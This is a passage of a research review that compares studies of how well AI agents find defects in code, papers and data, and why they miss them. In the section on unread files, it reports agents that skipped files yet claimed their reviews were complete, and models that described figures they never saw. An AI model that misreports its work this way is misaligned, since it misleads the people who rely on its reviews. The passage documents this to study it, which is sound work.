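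With the clearer wording, Terra, reading each program once, blocked 61.7% of the defective programs (95% confidence interval 48–76%) and 19.8% of the correct ones (13–27%). It can tell good scientific code from bad to some extent, but not reliably.

Haiku, which had written the programs, was much worse than Terra at reviewing them. Its recall was 46.9 points lower under both wordings, and with the clearer wording it blocked defective programs only slightly more often than correct ones. This may be because a model has trouble seeing its own mistakes or because Haiku is a small model, but this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

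The weakest part of this study is its reliance on SciCode's tests, some of which are faulty, as Hu and colleagues documented. Dong kept only the steps that Haiku passed in at least one of three attempts. This removes steps that were impossible to pass, but the tests may still label some correct programs as defective. Blocking such a program counts as a catch and approving it counts as a miss, so the true recall could be higher or lower than 61.7%.

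Some of the false alarms also had a real basis. A sample of 20 objections to programs counted as correct included real differences between the code and the task text, contradictions within SciCode's instructions, and cases where the tests were too weak to separate correct programs from incorrect ones.

Unlike the scientific programs, the short programs had already passed one set of tests. Terra also raised far more false alarms on the scientific code. The higher recall on scientific code therefore does not mean that it is easier to review.

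### When a paper and its code disagree

A program can pass every test and still differ from its paper's description. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real mismatches from 72 papers, mostly in AI. In one, the paper describes a layer that scales and shifts its input by two computed values, but the code first maps both values into the range from 0 to 1, which the paper does not mention.

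Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 92 mismatches between papers and their code from complaints that users had posted on GitHub and from published attempts to reproduce papers. They left out ordinary bugs and settings that a user can change without editing the code. They gave each of 22 models a paper with its full repository and asked for a list of mismatches. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 (46.7%).

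That figure may even overstate the models' ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 checked all 124 candidate cases, a person settled their disagreements, and 32 cases were removed. If any of those were real mismatches that both models failed to recognise, removing them made the test easier for similar models.

Memorization may also have raised the models' recall. When the models received only the code, their average recall on the real cases fell by about half, so they could still identify many mismatches without reading the paper. Some repositories describe the method in their documentation, and the models had probably seen some of the papers in training. Most of the leading models did worst on the most recent papers. Recall on unpublished work could therefore be lower than these figures suggest.

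#### Which mismatches the models missed

Baumgärtner and Gurevych sorted the mismatches between paper and code into three types. The models were best at noticing that the code lacked a step described in the paper. They were somewhat worse when the code did a step differently than the paper described, and worst when the code did something important that the paper left out. A reviewer can look for the first two types by checking each step in the paper against the code, but for the third has to decide which of hundreds of details in the code the paper should have mentioned. Recall also fell as the paper and code got longer.

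The models' reports were usually right. For 20 papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked three models' reports by hand and pooled the confirmed mismatches with those already known, for a list of 129. GPT-5 found 51.2% of the list, and 88.0% of its reports were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 41.1%, and 94.6% of its reports were correct. The smaller GPT-OSS 20B found the most, 55.8%, but only 69.9% of its reports were correct. As with Stone's pooled list, the models probably found a smaller share of all the mismatches that exist.

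#### Searching in both directions

*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that tries to catch the missed omissions by searching from the code as well as from the paper. One group of agents lists the paper's claims and looks for each in the code, while another lists the notable steps in the code and looks for each in the paper. The agents then reread the paper to check whether an apparent conflict comes from reading too much into a vague sentence. A filter removes details that don't matter to the particular paper. For example, storing numbers at lower precision is essential to a paper about compressing models but trivial in most others.

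On the same 92 mismatches, a single agent running GPT-5.4 had a recall of 58.7% and a precision of 91.5%. Telling it to search in both directions raised recall to 64.1% but lowered precision to 84.3%. Splitting the work between several agents, without Dude's extra checks, gave a recall of 75.0% and a precision of 74.2%. Dude had a recall of 80.4% and a precision of 93.7%, and used only 7% more tokens than the single agent.

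These percentages mean that the single agent found 54 mismatches and made 5 false reports, the plain group of agents found 69 and made 24, and Dude found 74 and made 5. The gains were largest for omissions from the paper, where Dude's recall averaged 28.5 points higher than a single agent's across four models.

Dude still missed 18 of the 92 cases, and there are reasons to expect it to do worse elsewhere. Liu and colleagues built the system they were testing, and they compared different numbers of checking rounds on the same 92 cases. Its agents could also search the web for works that a paper cites. The answers come from public GitHub posts and published reports, so an agent could in principle have found an answer online. Precision looks good partly because Liu and colleagues left valid mismatches out of the score if they were missing from the official list.

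A second test on 20 recent conference papers supports the result. Dude reported 45 valid mismatches and 3 invalid ones, compared with 29 and 3 for a single agent. These papers had no official list of mismatches, so nobody knows how many both missed.

The single agent's 58.7% is higher than the earlier study's 46.7%, but the difference isn't a reliable measure of progress because the two studies used different models to decide whether a report matched a known mismatch.

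### Errors planted in papers

Two studies from 2025 show that the share of errors a model finds depends a lot on which errors are chosen. Both tested GPT-5 on papers with planted errors, and it found 39.1% of them in one study and 60.0% in the other.

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built *FLAWS*, a set of 713 papers with one planted error each, and deliberately made the errors hard to find. They had GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro pick a central claim in a paper accepted at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and change the text so that the claim no longer held. A fresh copy of the same model removed errors it judged too easy. Another copy then tried to find each remaining error, and the researchers discarded every one it found.

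At the last filtering step, GPT-5 found 726 of the 1,358 errors it had planted (53%), and Gemini found 47% of its own. The models knew that someone had planted an error, which probably helped. The errors they found were discarded, so the final benchmark measures recall on errors that a strong model had already missed once.

Xi and colleagues asked five models to list up to ten suspicious passages in each paper, with the most serious first. GPT-5's list included the planted error in 39.1% of papers, compared with 35.2% for DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1, 23.4% for Grok 4, 21.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 and DeepSeek typically listed nine passages and the others four or five, so part of their lead came from making more guesses. GPT-5 ranked the error first in 9.0% of papers and in its top three in 19.2%.

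The 60.0% comes from Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*. They planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers and did not remove the ones that a model could find. Some were simple, such as a miscalculation or a wrong citation, and others required knowledge of advanced mathematics. Their checker uses GPT-5 to list mistakes, then uses it again to remove false positives. It found 66.7% of the mistakes in mathematics and 53.8% of those in cross-references, such as a pointer to the wrong table. The second pass was meant to improve precision, so it may have lowered recall.

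#### Newer models and longer instructions

Newer models do better when they get detailed instructions. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Each altered copy contained one error in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in how the paper described a cited work and one general error, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the text. The exception was one astrophysics paper, which had too few equations for a mathematical error.

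The reviewers received either a one-sentence request for a referee's report or 978 lines of instructions on what to check and how.

| Share of planted errors found | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
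| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

The models were given a one-sentence request for a review, with no instruction to list errors. A model might have detected a wrong sign but left it out of a general report, so the low scores reflect what the models reported as well as what they could find. Many researchers request reviews this way, however, and the scores show what they would get.

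Claude Code could run programs and fetch cited papers in every test. On the astrophysics papers, it wrote no scripts when given the short request and 21 when given the long instructions. With those scripts, it found 91% of the numerical errors, compared with 79% for the same model without tools. It never fetched a cited paper and found only 27% of the citation errors.

Zubeldia and colleagues also tested their own reviewer, SKEPTHICAL. It combines models from three companies, checks equations and numbers with ordinary software, and always retrieves the cited papers. It found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning.

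Retrieval helped in astrophysics, where SKEPTHICAL, which retrieves the papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors and no other system found more than 26.7%. In machine learning, SKEPTHICAL found 53.3%, slightly fewer than several systems that did not retrieve the papers. The models probably knew the machine learning literature better, so they could spot more of the errors from general knowledge of the field.

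SKEPTHICAL's overall lead may be due to the wording of the competing prompt. GPT-5.5 alone reached 68.9% in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning with a shorter version of the long instructions, and neither difference from SKEPTHICAL is statistically significant.

The share of errors found varied even more among systems that people can already use. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the first 15 pages of a paper, found 40.7% of the errors in astrophysics. Two small open models trained specifically to review papers found less than 3% in either field, though such models can write fluent reports.

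Even the three strongest systems found only between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. A panel of three models decided whether each review had identified an error, and a person checked these decisions for only one paper.

### How many of the flags are false?

To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues had every reviewer read the 30 papers without planted errors. SKEPTHICAL raised 106 flags on the 15 astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and the evaluators judged 2.8% of the flags false. They judged 4.0% of its 99 flags on the machine-learning papers false. For GPT-5.5 with the long instructions, the shares were 3.4% in astrophysics and 13% in machine learning.

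Ordinary preprints contain errors of their own, so most of the flags were not false, though this count includes some that were too unclear to judge. Another model had also set aside the vaguer criticisms before anyone judged the rest, which makes every reviewer look more precise. The evaluators used SKEPTHICAL's own mathematics module to check the flags about mathematics, which could favour SKEPTHICAL if its reviewer and the module make the same mistakes.

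Flags about mathematics need the most caution. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematics flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. The models were good at finding planted errors in mathematics, but they also often objected to correct mathematics.

Bianchi and colleagues took 60 published papers in which their checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, and had people review all 316 of its flags. The reviewers confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The reviewers had built the checker themselves, and the 60 papers were not a random sample of everything it had read.

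This is far above the 6.1% precision that Son and colleagues measured for o3. GPT-5 is a stronger model, but Bianchi and colleagues also judged each report individually instead of scoring it against a fixed list of errors.

The checker was less good at identifying which mistakes mattered. The human reviewers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes potentially serious, and the checker had marked 62 of those as serious. Someone who read only the flags marked serious would have missed the other 24.

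Across 2,500 published AI papers, the checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. If its measured precision and recall held across all of them, the true average would be about 6.5. This is a rough estimate, because precision was measured on real mistakes in one set of papers and recall on planted mistakes in another. If real mistakes are harder to find than planted ones, the true average is higher.

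### The figures side by side

The table gives each study's main result. The last column shows the share of sound items that a reviewer wrongly flagged, or the nearest available figure if the study did not measure this.

| Study | Material | Source of truth | Model or system | Recall | False-positive rate or nearest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, short programs | 110 defective and 150 correct programs | Hidden tests | GPT-5.6 Terra, one reading | 10.7% | About 4.5% of correct programs (calculated) |
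| Dong, scientific code | 81 defective and 150 correct programs | Scientists' tests, some of them faulty | GPT-5.6 Terra, one reading, step named | 61.7% | 19.8% of correct programs |
| Baumgärtner and Gurevych | 92 mismatches between papers and code | GitHub posts and reproduction reports | Gemini 3.1 Pro; GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% each | Not measured for these two on the full set |
| Liu and colleagues | The same 92 mismatches | The same | GPT-5.4, single agent | 58.7% | 8.5% of scored reports |
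| Liu and colleagues | The same 92 mismatches | The same | Dude with GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 6.3% of scored reports |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 papers with one planted error each | Record of the planted errors | GPT-5, up to ten passages | 39.1% | Not scored |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 errors planted in 30 preprints | Record of the planted errors | GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% astrophysics, 81.1% machine learning | 3.4% and 13% of flags on unaltered papers |
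| Zubeldia and colleagues | The same 357 errors | The same | SKEPTHICAL | 70.6% astrophysics, 76.7% machine learning | 2.8% and 4.0% of flags on unaltered papers |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 mistakes planted in copies of five papers | Record of the planted mistakes | Two-stage GPT-5 checker | 60.0% | 16.8% of flags, on 60 other papers |

Averaging the recall column would not predict how well a reviewer will do, because the researchers chose their errors in ways that raise or lower recall. Dong's short programs had already passed a set of tests, and Xi and colleagues kept only errors that a strong model had missed, so both sets lack easy cases, while Bianchi and colleagues kept theirs. Nobody knows which mixture is closest to the errors in a typical research project.

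The studies also differ in what counts as finding an error. Dong's code studies count any blocking finding, even if its reason is wrong, while the studies of papers require the reviewer to identify the specific error. The models span more than a year of rapid development, and no model appears in every study, so a difference between two rows may come from the model, the material or the scoring.

The figures in the last column can't be averaged either. Only Dong reports the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flagged, while the others report the share of flags that were wrong. The same result can look very different on the two measures. For example, SKEPTHICAL's 2.8% in astrophysics is three false flags, but if they fell in three different papers, it raised a false alarm on 20% of the papers it read.

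## Why do agents miss what they were told to look for?

The best evidence on why agents miss faults comes from experiments that change one thing, such as the wording of the request, and keep the faulty material the same. Several such experiments support some of the causes, but the only evidence for others is patterns that researchers noticed afterwards. Recall figures measure how many of the faults agents find, so they don't explain why agents miss the rest.

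### Nobody wrote down what counts as correct

Suppose a program that should return the second-largest number in a list is given 5, 5, 3. The answer is 5 if repeated numbers count separately and 3 if they don't. If the description doesn't specify which and the hidden test accepts only 3, a program that returns 5 counts as defective, but a reviewer has no grounds for blocking it.

The example is invented, but many of the defects missed in Dong's study of short programs may be of this kind. Of the 57 defective programs that three models never flagged, two model raters judged that 44 had unclear descriptions. They agreed for only 2 that the description was clear and the visible tests had never tried the input.

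Both raters did this after the results were in, and neither was independent. One was the agent that ran the study, which knew which claim was being tested. The other, GPT-6 Astra, was one of the three models whose misses defined the set of 57 programs. An earlier classification of the same programs, which asked different questions, attributed 46 of the 57 misses to unusual inputs that the visible tests did not cover. A third rater, GPT-5.6 Luna, considered 38 of the 57 descriptions unsettled, but it contradicted itself on 4 of the 11 programs it saw twice.

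One outside check comes from another research group, which had already named twelve problems in one of the collections as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Eleven of them appear among Dong's defective programs, and the two raters had called nine of those eleven unsettled.

Agents sometimes flag a defective program even when the description is unclear. The two raters judged the description unclear for 68 of the 110 defective programs, and when Dong pooled 40 readings, 43 of those 68 had been flagged at least once.

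Dong also tried changing the descriptions. A model saw the inputs on which a program failed, but not the right answers, and added one rule to the description about how the program should behave. A reviewer then reread 32 of the missed programs. With the added rule, it identified the behaviour that the hidden tests expected in 9 of them, compared with none when it had the original description or other added text of the same length. In the other 23, the model had guessed a rule that contradicted the hidden tests. The 9 successes came from only five problems, and a test that allows for this gives p = 0.06. Unclear descriptions therefore probably explain some of the misses, but the study does not establish how many.

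### Faults that a reviewer noticed but played down

A reviewer may notice a problem but decide that it isn't serious enough to report or to mark as blocking. In Dong's comparison of reviewers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised blocking findings on only a minority of the programs it commented on, while GPT-5.6 Terra raised them on all but a few.

A team that reads only blocking findings would miss Sonnet's comments on 61 of the 110 defective programs, but it would also avoid comments on 46 of the 150 correct ones. For Terra, the counts are 5 defective programs and 5 correct ones. Dong did not check how many of the 61 comments described the real defect, so it isn't clear how many defects Sonnet had noticed.

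*ProReviewer* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It describes a system that keeps a log while it reviews a paper. The system found 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers, one per paper. Some of the errors counted as missed were in its log but not in its final review.

A model can also look more capable because it comments more readily. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) compared Sonnet 4.6 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on 50 real code changes with 136 known issues. Haiku found 56 of the issues and made 116 false reports, while Sonnet found 30 and made 55 false reports. About a third of each model's reports were right, so the main difference was that Haiku made twice as many.

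The gap between models can be much wider than this. *EEGAgentBench* (2026) had agents look for seizures in recordings of brain activity. GPT-5.6 Sol raised a false alarm on 12.1% of the seizure-free recordings but found nothing in 49.3% of those with a seizure. GLM-5.1 missed only 29.3% of the recordings with a seizure but raised a false alarm on 96.4% of the seizure-free ones.

### What the instruction asked for

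In one of Dong's experiments, Terra received an extra sentence telling it to find what the visible tests did not cover. Terra flagged 10 of 56 defective programs when it read each program once without that sentence, and 25 with it. With the sentence, it also flagged seven more of the 56 correct programs, a rise of 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3.6 to 26.8).

Each program was then sent back for one revision. The share that passed the hidden tests afterwards was 5.4 percentage points higher with the sentence than without it. The interval runs from −0.9 to 12.1, so the experiment does not establish that the extra flags led to better programs.

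A larger experiment showed that the sentence also increases false alarms. Over eight readings of all 110 defective programs, it raised Terra's recall from 30.0% to 60.9% and its false-positive rate from 16.0% to 36.7%. For Sonnet, a model from another company, recall rose by 20.9 points and the false-positive rate by 8.0 points over four readings. The sentence clearly helps reviewers catch more defects, but some of the gain comes from their objecting more often to everything.

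Instructions also matter when models review papers, as Zubeldia and colleagues found with their 978 lines of guidance. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found a similar effect with much less text. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 55 conference papers containing 145 planted errors. They reported 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when the prompt also told them to cross-check the numbers, figures and references. Even with that instruction, they missed 78% of the errors, and Alharbi does not report how many false alarms it added.

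The requested format of an answer can also affect how much an agent finds. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), models reconstructed cyberattacks from logs. In one scenario, asking for a list of attack steps with their times, instead of a narrative, raised recall to 96% for the Claude and DeepSeek models.

### More material to read

Irrelevant material makes models worse at understanding code. *Trace Gadgets* (2025) describes a test in which models predicted a function's output as researchers added more and more unrelated functions to the input. Accuracy fell, especially for smaller models. The function and the question stayed the same, so the extra length must have caused the drop. But predicting an output is a different task from finding a fault.

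*WitnessGym* (2026) comes closer to real review by requiring coding agents to prove that a bug exists by writing a test that exposes it. One experiment used 400 cases of the same type of bug, a reversed condition, and varied the length of the execution context, the running code an agent has to follow to reach the bug. Between the shortest and longest contexts, the success rate fell from 80% to 52% for Codex with GPT-5.4 and from 44% to 20% for OpenHands with Devstral-2-123B, even though the agents had the relevant context available.

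Kumar and colleagues report a much steeper fall, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of length. Haiku's F1 was 0.657 on code changes of fewer than ten lines and 0.043 on changes of more than 150 lines. Almost all the short changes contained planted bugs, while all the long ones came from real projects, whose bugs may have been harder to find at any length.

Agents can do worse on long material even when they don't skip any of it. Another task in *EEGAgentBench* is to label the stages of sleep in a recording, and 28 of 29 models did worse on recordings of at least 20 hours than on those under eight hours. In one pair of examples, GPT-5.6 Sol labelled every segment but scored 0.570 on a 7.4-hour recording and 0.430 on a 21.9-hour one, though the longer recording may also have been harder in other ways.

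In Alharbi's study, adding figures to the papers also lowered recall under the ordinary request, from 11% to 6% for Qwen and from 18% to 14% for Pixtral. Giving a weak reviewer more information about a paper can therefore make it miss more.

The position of a fault may matter too, but the results conflict. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), which tested mainly small models, found that errors in financial documents were hardest to detect in the middle and easiest near the end. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) concludes that models can overlook vulnerable lines near the end of a file, based on an experiment that moved the same lines around within files of different sizes.

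Faults are also harder to find when the evidence for them is scattered. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model that checked a food-ordering agent's conversations had steadily lower recall the more turns a problem spanned. This may be why Terra flagged none of the data tables with duplicated rows or a shuffled column in Dong's study, since both faults show up only when a reader compares many rows.

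### Files the agent never opened

An agent chooses what to read and can easily leave something out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. The files for each job all fitted within every model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), but in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file completely unread.

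The measure was lenient because it counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else. Among the runs that read every file by this measure, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

The agents rarely disclosed the gaps in their final reports. In 52.8% of the 774 incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention that anything was missing, although the prompt had asked it to explain how it scoped its review. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR used for its investigation, left files unread in 59 of 100 runs and admitted it in 3 of them.

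Leaving files unread caused agents to miss defects. Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each job. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that falsely claimed their review was complete missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file.

These rates probably don't apply to easier jobs. Smyth and colleagues designed these jobs to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, was used to judge which reports were misleading, but the counts of unread files come directly from the record of each agent's actions.

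When the older models in Alharbi's study reviewed papers without access to the figures, half of their reviews described figures anyway, although the models had been instructed to write "not assessable" in that case.

Sometimes an agent misses something because the software around the model dropped the material before the model saw it. The system in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* searches logs and passes extracts to a model. One search kept only the top ten items in each category, which cut off an eleventh internet address that the attackers had used. In another case, raising the prompt limit from 20,000 to 60,000 characters increased recall from 27% to 98%, so a user who saw only the first result might well have blamed the model.

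### Reassuring notes that happen to be false

Reviewers usually see code or data together with comments, a description of the change or the results of an earlier check, and any of these can be wrong.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested a model on 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each pair consisting of a version with a security flaw and the repaired version. With each function, the model received notes that appeared to come from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, or false alarms that an existing check was missing.

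False assurances that a check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by 11 points for DeepSeek's chat model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven other models, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it. The model looked for the check and found it when told it was missing, but had no reason to look when told it was present.

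This is the strongest evidence that uncritical reading causes misses, because the code stayed the same and only the truth of the notes changed. But the models saw only single functions, and an agent that could run the code might have found that a note was false.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested eight models with three kinds of misleading context: how the request was framed, an earlier opinion about the code, and information that made its source seem more or less trustworthy. Framing had the largest effect. Models often changed their verdict from safe to vulnerable but couldn't identify the vulnerability, so a warning can lead a model to the correct verdict even when it hasn't found the problem.

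Not every cue has an effect. In Alharbi's study, giving a paper's authors prestigious or obscure affiliations did not change how many errors the models found. Liu and Gao cite work by Thornton, based on only 100 samples, in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models.

Models can also accept errors too readily when they check data that someone else collected. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) describes a test in which researchers deliberately put errors into a table of facts taken from ten publications. The model confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed all 40 cells in which the researchers swapped entries between rows or columns, and cited page numbers to support the wrong entries. The test was small and had no comparison in which the model extracted the facts itself, so it doesn't show whether seeing the wrong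 answers caused the mistakes.

The uncritical summaries in METR's investigation may have had a similar cause. The malicious change to the Hugging Face repository came with a harmless-sounding description, which worked as a false assurance. Nobody tested whether the analysis agent would have judged the change differently without that description.

### What better prompting can and can't fix

Prompting works best when the reviewer could have found the fault but wasn't looking for it or didn't judge it worth reporting. It usually also produces more false alarms, which someone has to sort through. Asking a model to grade its findings differently may achieve less than asking it to look for something specific. When Dong gave Sonnet a rule about grading, its recall rose by only 0.9 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 4.5. Reading the findings that the model graded as minor is simpler than changing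 how it grades them.

Telling a model to be sceptical does not reliably improve its accuracy. Liu and Gao found that their best instruction, which presented the assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions, but the gain did not recur on new ones. Checking each note in a separate request and then showing the reviewer which notes had failed raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on 300 new pairs. The gain was about half as large for a second model and was not statistically significant.

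Detailed prompts can even make agents less accurate. In a small preliminary test by Liu and Gao, DeepSeek's chat model judged both functions correctly in 10 of 30 pairs of functions without notes, but in only 5 or 6 when it had to work through the analyser's facts as a checklist. It was more likely to call the code safe after finishing the list.

An instruction can get an agent to read more without getting it to disclose what it skipped. When Smyth and colleagues required six models to split the work among sub-agents, more of the reviews covered every file. But when a review was still incomplete, the models failed to disclose the gap 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. A prompt can't restore log entries that a search has already discarded, or shorten a 20-hour recording. Those problems need different settings or smaller pieces of work.

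Unclear specifications are the hardest problem for a reviewer to fix, because someone who knows what the program is supposed to do has to write it down. A model asked to supply the missing details will guess, and in Dong's experiment the guess contradicted the hidden tests in 23 of 32 cases.

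## Does asking the same model again find more?

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same model can flag a program on one run and pass it on the next. Running it again may therefore reveal faults that it missed the first time, but may also produce new false alarms.

### What extra readings should add

Suppose one reading has a chance pᵢ of finding fault i. It misses the fault with probability 1 − pᵢ, so K independent readings all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ. The expected union recall is the average, over all N faults, of the chance that at least one reading succeeds:

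U(K) = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ]

The gain from further readings depends on both the average chance of finding a fault and how much that chance varies from fault to fault. The table shows three invented sets of 100 faults. One reading finds ten faults on average in each set, but the results of further readings differ greatly between the sets.

| Chance that one reading finds each fault | Found in 1 reading | Found in 8 readings | Found in 100 readings |
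|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for all 100 faults | 10 | 57 | 100 |
| 50% for 20 faults, zero for 80 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 82% for 10 faults, 2% for 90 | 10 | 23 | 88 |

When some faults are easy to find and others nearly impossible, the reviewer mostly finds the easy ones again in later readings. The second and third sets look similar after eight readings, although the reviewer could still find many more faults in the third and none in the second.

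### Eight readings of the same programs

In Dong's study of short programs, GPT-5.6 Terra blocked an average of 10.7% of the defective programs per reading. If every defective program had the same 10.7% chance of being blocked each time, Terra would block about 60% of them at least once in eight readings (1 − 0.893⁸). It blocked 30.0% (95% confidence interval 20.0–40.7%), so some defects must have been much easier for it to notice than others. Terra also blocked 16.0% of the correct programs at least once (10.1–22.3%).

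Recall was still rising when Dong stopped. The fourth reading added 2.9 points and the eighth added 1.93 (1.14–2.78), above the 1.0-point threshold Dong had set in advance for calling the curve flat. A fitted curve levels off at 31.5%, but Dong treats that figure as an extrapolation. This caution is justified, because a program with a 2% chance of being found in each reading would be missed by all eight about 85% of the time. A large group of such programs would make the curve appear to be reaching a limit.

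False alarms build up in the same way, since each correct program has its own chance of being wrongly flagged. Between two and eight readings, Terra's recall rose by 1.63 to 1.68 points for each extra point of false positives. On scientific code, with the task framed around one step, going from one reading to eight raised recall by only about 0.7 points for each extra point of false positives.

Repetition did nothing for some kinds of fault, such as the duplicated rows in Dong's data tables, which Terra missed in all four readings.

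### When the verdict hardly changes

The temperature setting controls how random a model's word choices are. At temperature 0, the model nearly always picks the most probable next word, so it tends to give the same answer each time. Dong's software used temperature 0 for the Claude models but could not set a temperature for Terra.

Over eight readings, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on only 3 of the 110 defective programs. The share it caught at least once rose by 1.8 percentage points, to about 17%. Haiku caught about 15% in a single reading, compared with Terra's 10.7%, but Terra was well ahead after eight. Dong did not run the two models at matched temperatures, so it isn't clear how much of Haiku's small gain comes from the setting and how much from the model. Either way, a small gain from repeated readings does not show that a reviewer has found everything it could.

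Repetition also adds little when a model finds the same faults nearly every time. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), models scanned the same code five times. Of the 158 findings that matched a vulnerability reported by Snyk's own scanner, 134 appeared in all five scans, compared with only 14% of the models' other findings. A second scan would therefore have added few known vulnerabilities but many new reports to check. Snyk sells the scanner used as the reference, and some of the unmatched findings may have been real vulnerabilities it missed.

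### Merging several reports

When a model reviews the same work ten times, its reports overlap, and another model call can merge them into one. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Half contained issues that human reviewers had raised, an average of 1.9 per pull request. The other half had no known issues, so any comment on them counted as a false alarm.

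In this method, called Multi-Review, a tool called PR-Review reviewed each pull request 1, 3, 5 or 10 times. Another model call then combined the reports, keeping the valid points and discarding the erroneous ones. For the main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash did both the reviewing and the merging.

| | One review, no merging | Ten reviews, merged |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 13.9% | 30.4% |
| Precision (calculated from recall and F1) | 16.9% | 17.1% |
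| F1 | 15.3% | 21.9% |

Zeng and colleagues report this as a 43.67% gain in F1 over a single review by the same tool and model, which is 6.7 points in absolute terms. This was the largest gain. Two of the smaller Qwen 2.5 models gained 19% and 26%.

Merging doubled recall and kept precision steady, while pooling every comment would probably have done worse. But merging also gave readers of the report more to check. Across the 1,000 pull requests, the number of real issues found rose from about 130 to about 290, and false alarms rose from about 650 to about 1,400.

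The starting point was also low. The same tool reached an F1 of 19.4% in a single review with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so using a better model would have produced much of the improvement without repetition. Both models date from 2025. The absolute precision figures may understate the tool's real precision, because a useful comment counted as a false alarm if no human reviewer had made it. About two thirds of the listed issues concerned how easy the code would be to maintain, a matter on which reviewers often disagree.

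### Three reviewers and a validator

*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a second model call could remove the extra false alarms. The study used C++ code from the recommendation service of Kuaishou, a short-video company, and looked for bugs that had caused the company losses.

Each test used one or three reviewers running Llama 3.1 405B, and each reviewer submitted its five most serious comments. A "meta-reviewer" then merged the comments. In some tests, a "validator" next checked the code, scored each comment on whether it was trivial, whether the problem existed and how serious it was, and discarded comments with low scores.

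| Setup | Key bugs found | Share of comments that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 26.7% | 83.3% |
| Three reviewers | 31.1% | 87.8% |
| One reviewer and validator | 11.1% | 69.3% |
| Three reviewers and validator | 20.0% | 75.4% |

The percentages fit a set of 45 bugs, so these rows correspond to 12, 14, 5 and 9 bugs found. Two extra reviewers found two more bugs, but the validator then rejected five of the 14. The full system therefore found fewer bugs than one reviewer without a validator, though a smaller share of its comments were false.

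Lu and colleagues combine the two measures in a score similar to F1, on which the full system scored 22.1 and the single reviewer without a validator scored 20.6. These results come from one of four methods of selecting the surrounding code for the reviewers to read. With each of the other three, the single reviewer without a validator scored higher than the full system. A validator helps when false alarms are the main problem, but this experiment gives little reason to expect a better result overall.

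#### Keeping only what several readings agree on

The meta-reviewer also dropped comments that only one of several reviewers had made. This kind of voting can discard the faults that extra readings are meant to find. A fault with a 10% chance of being found in each reading has a 27% chance of being found at least once in three readings, but only a 3% chance of being found at least twice. A fault with an 80% chance per reading is found at least twice 90% of the time.

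Voting makes more sense when the model is judging existing findings rather than searching for new ones. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) recommends a majority vote over several runs, such as three, when a model decides whether a warning from a conventional code analyser is real. The analyser has already flagged the possible bugs, and voting makes the model's decisions about them more stable.

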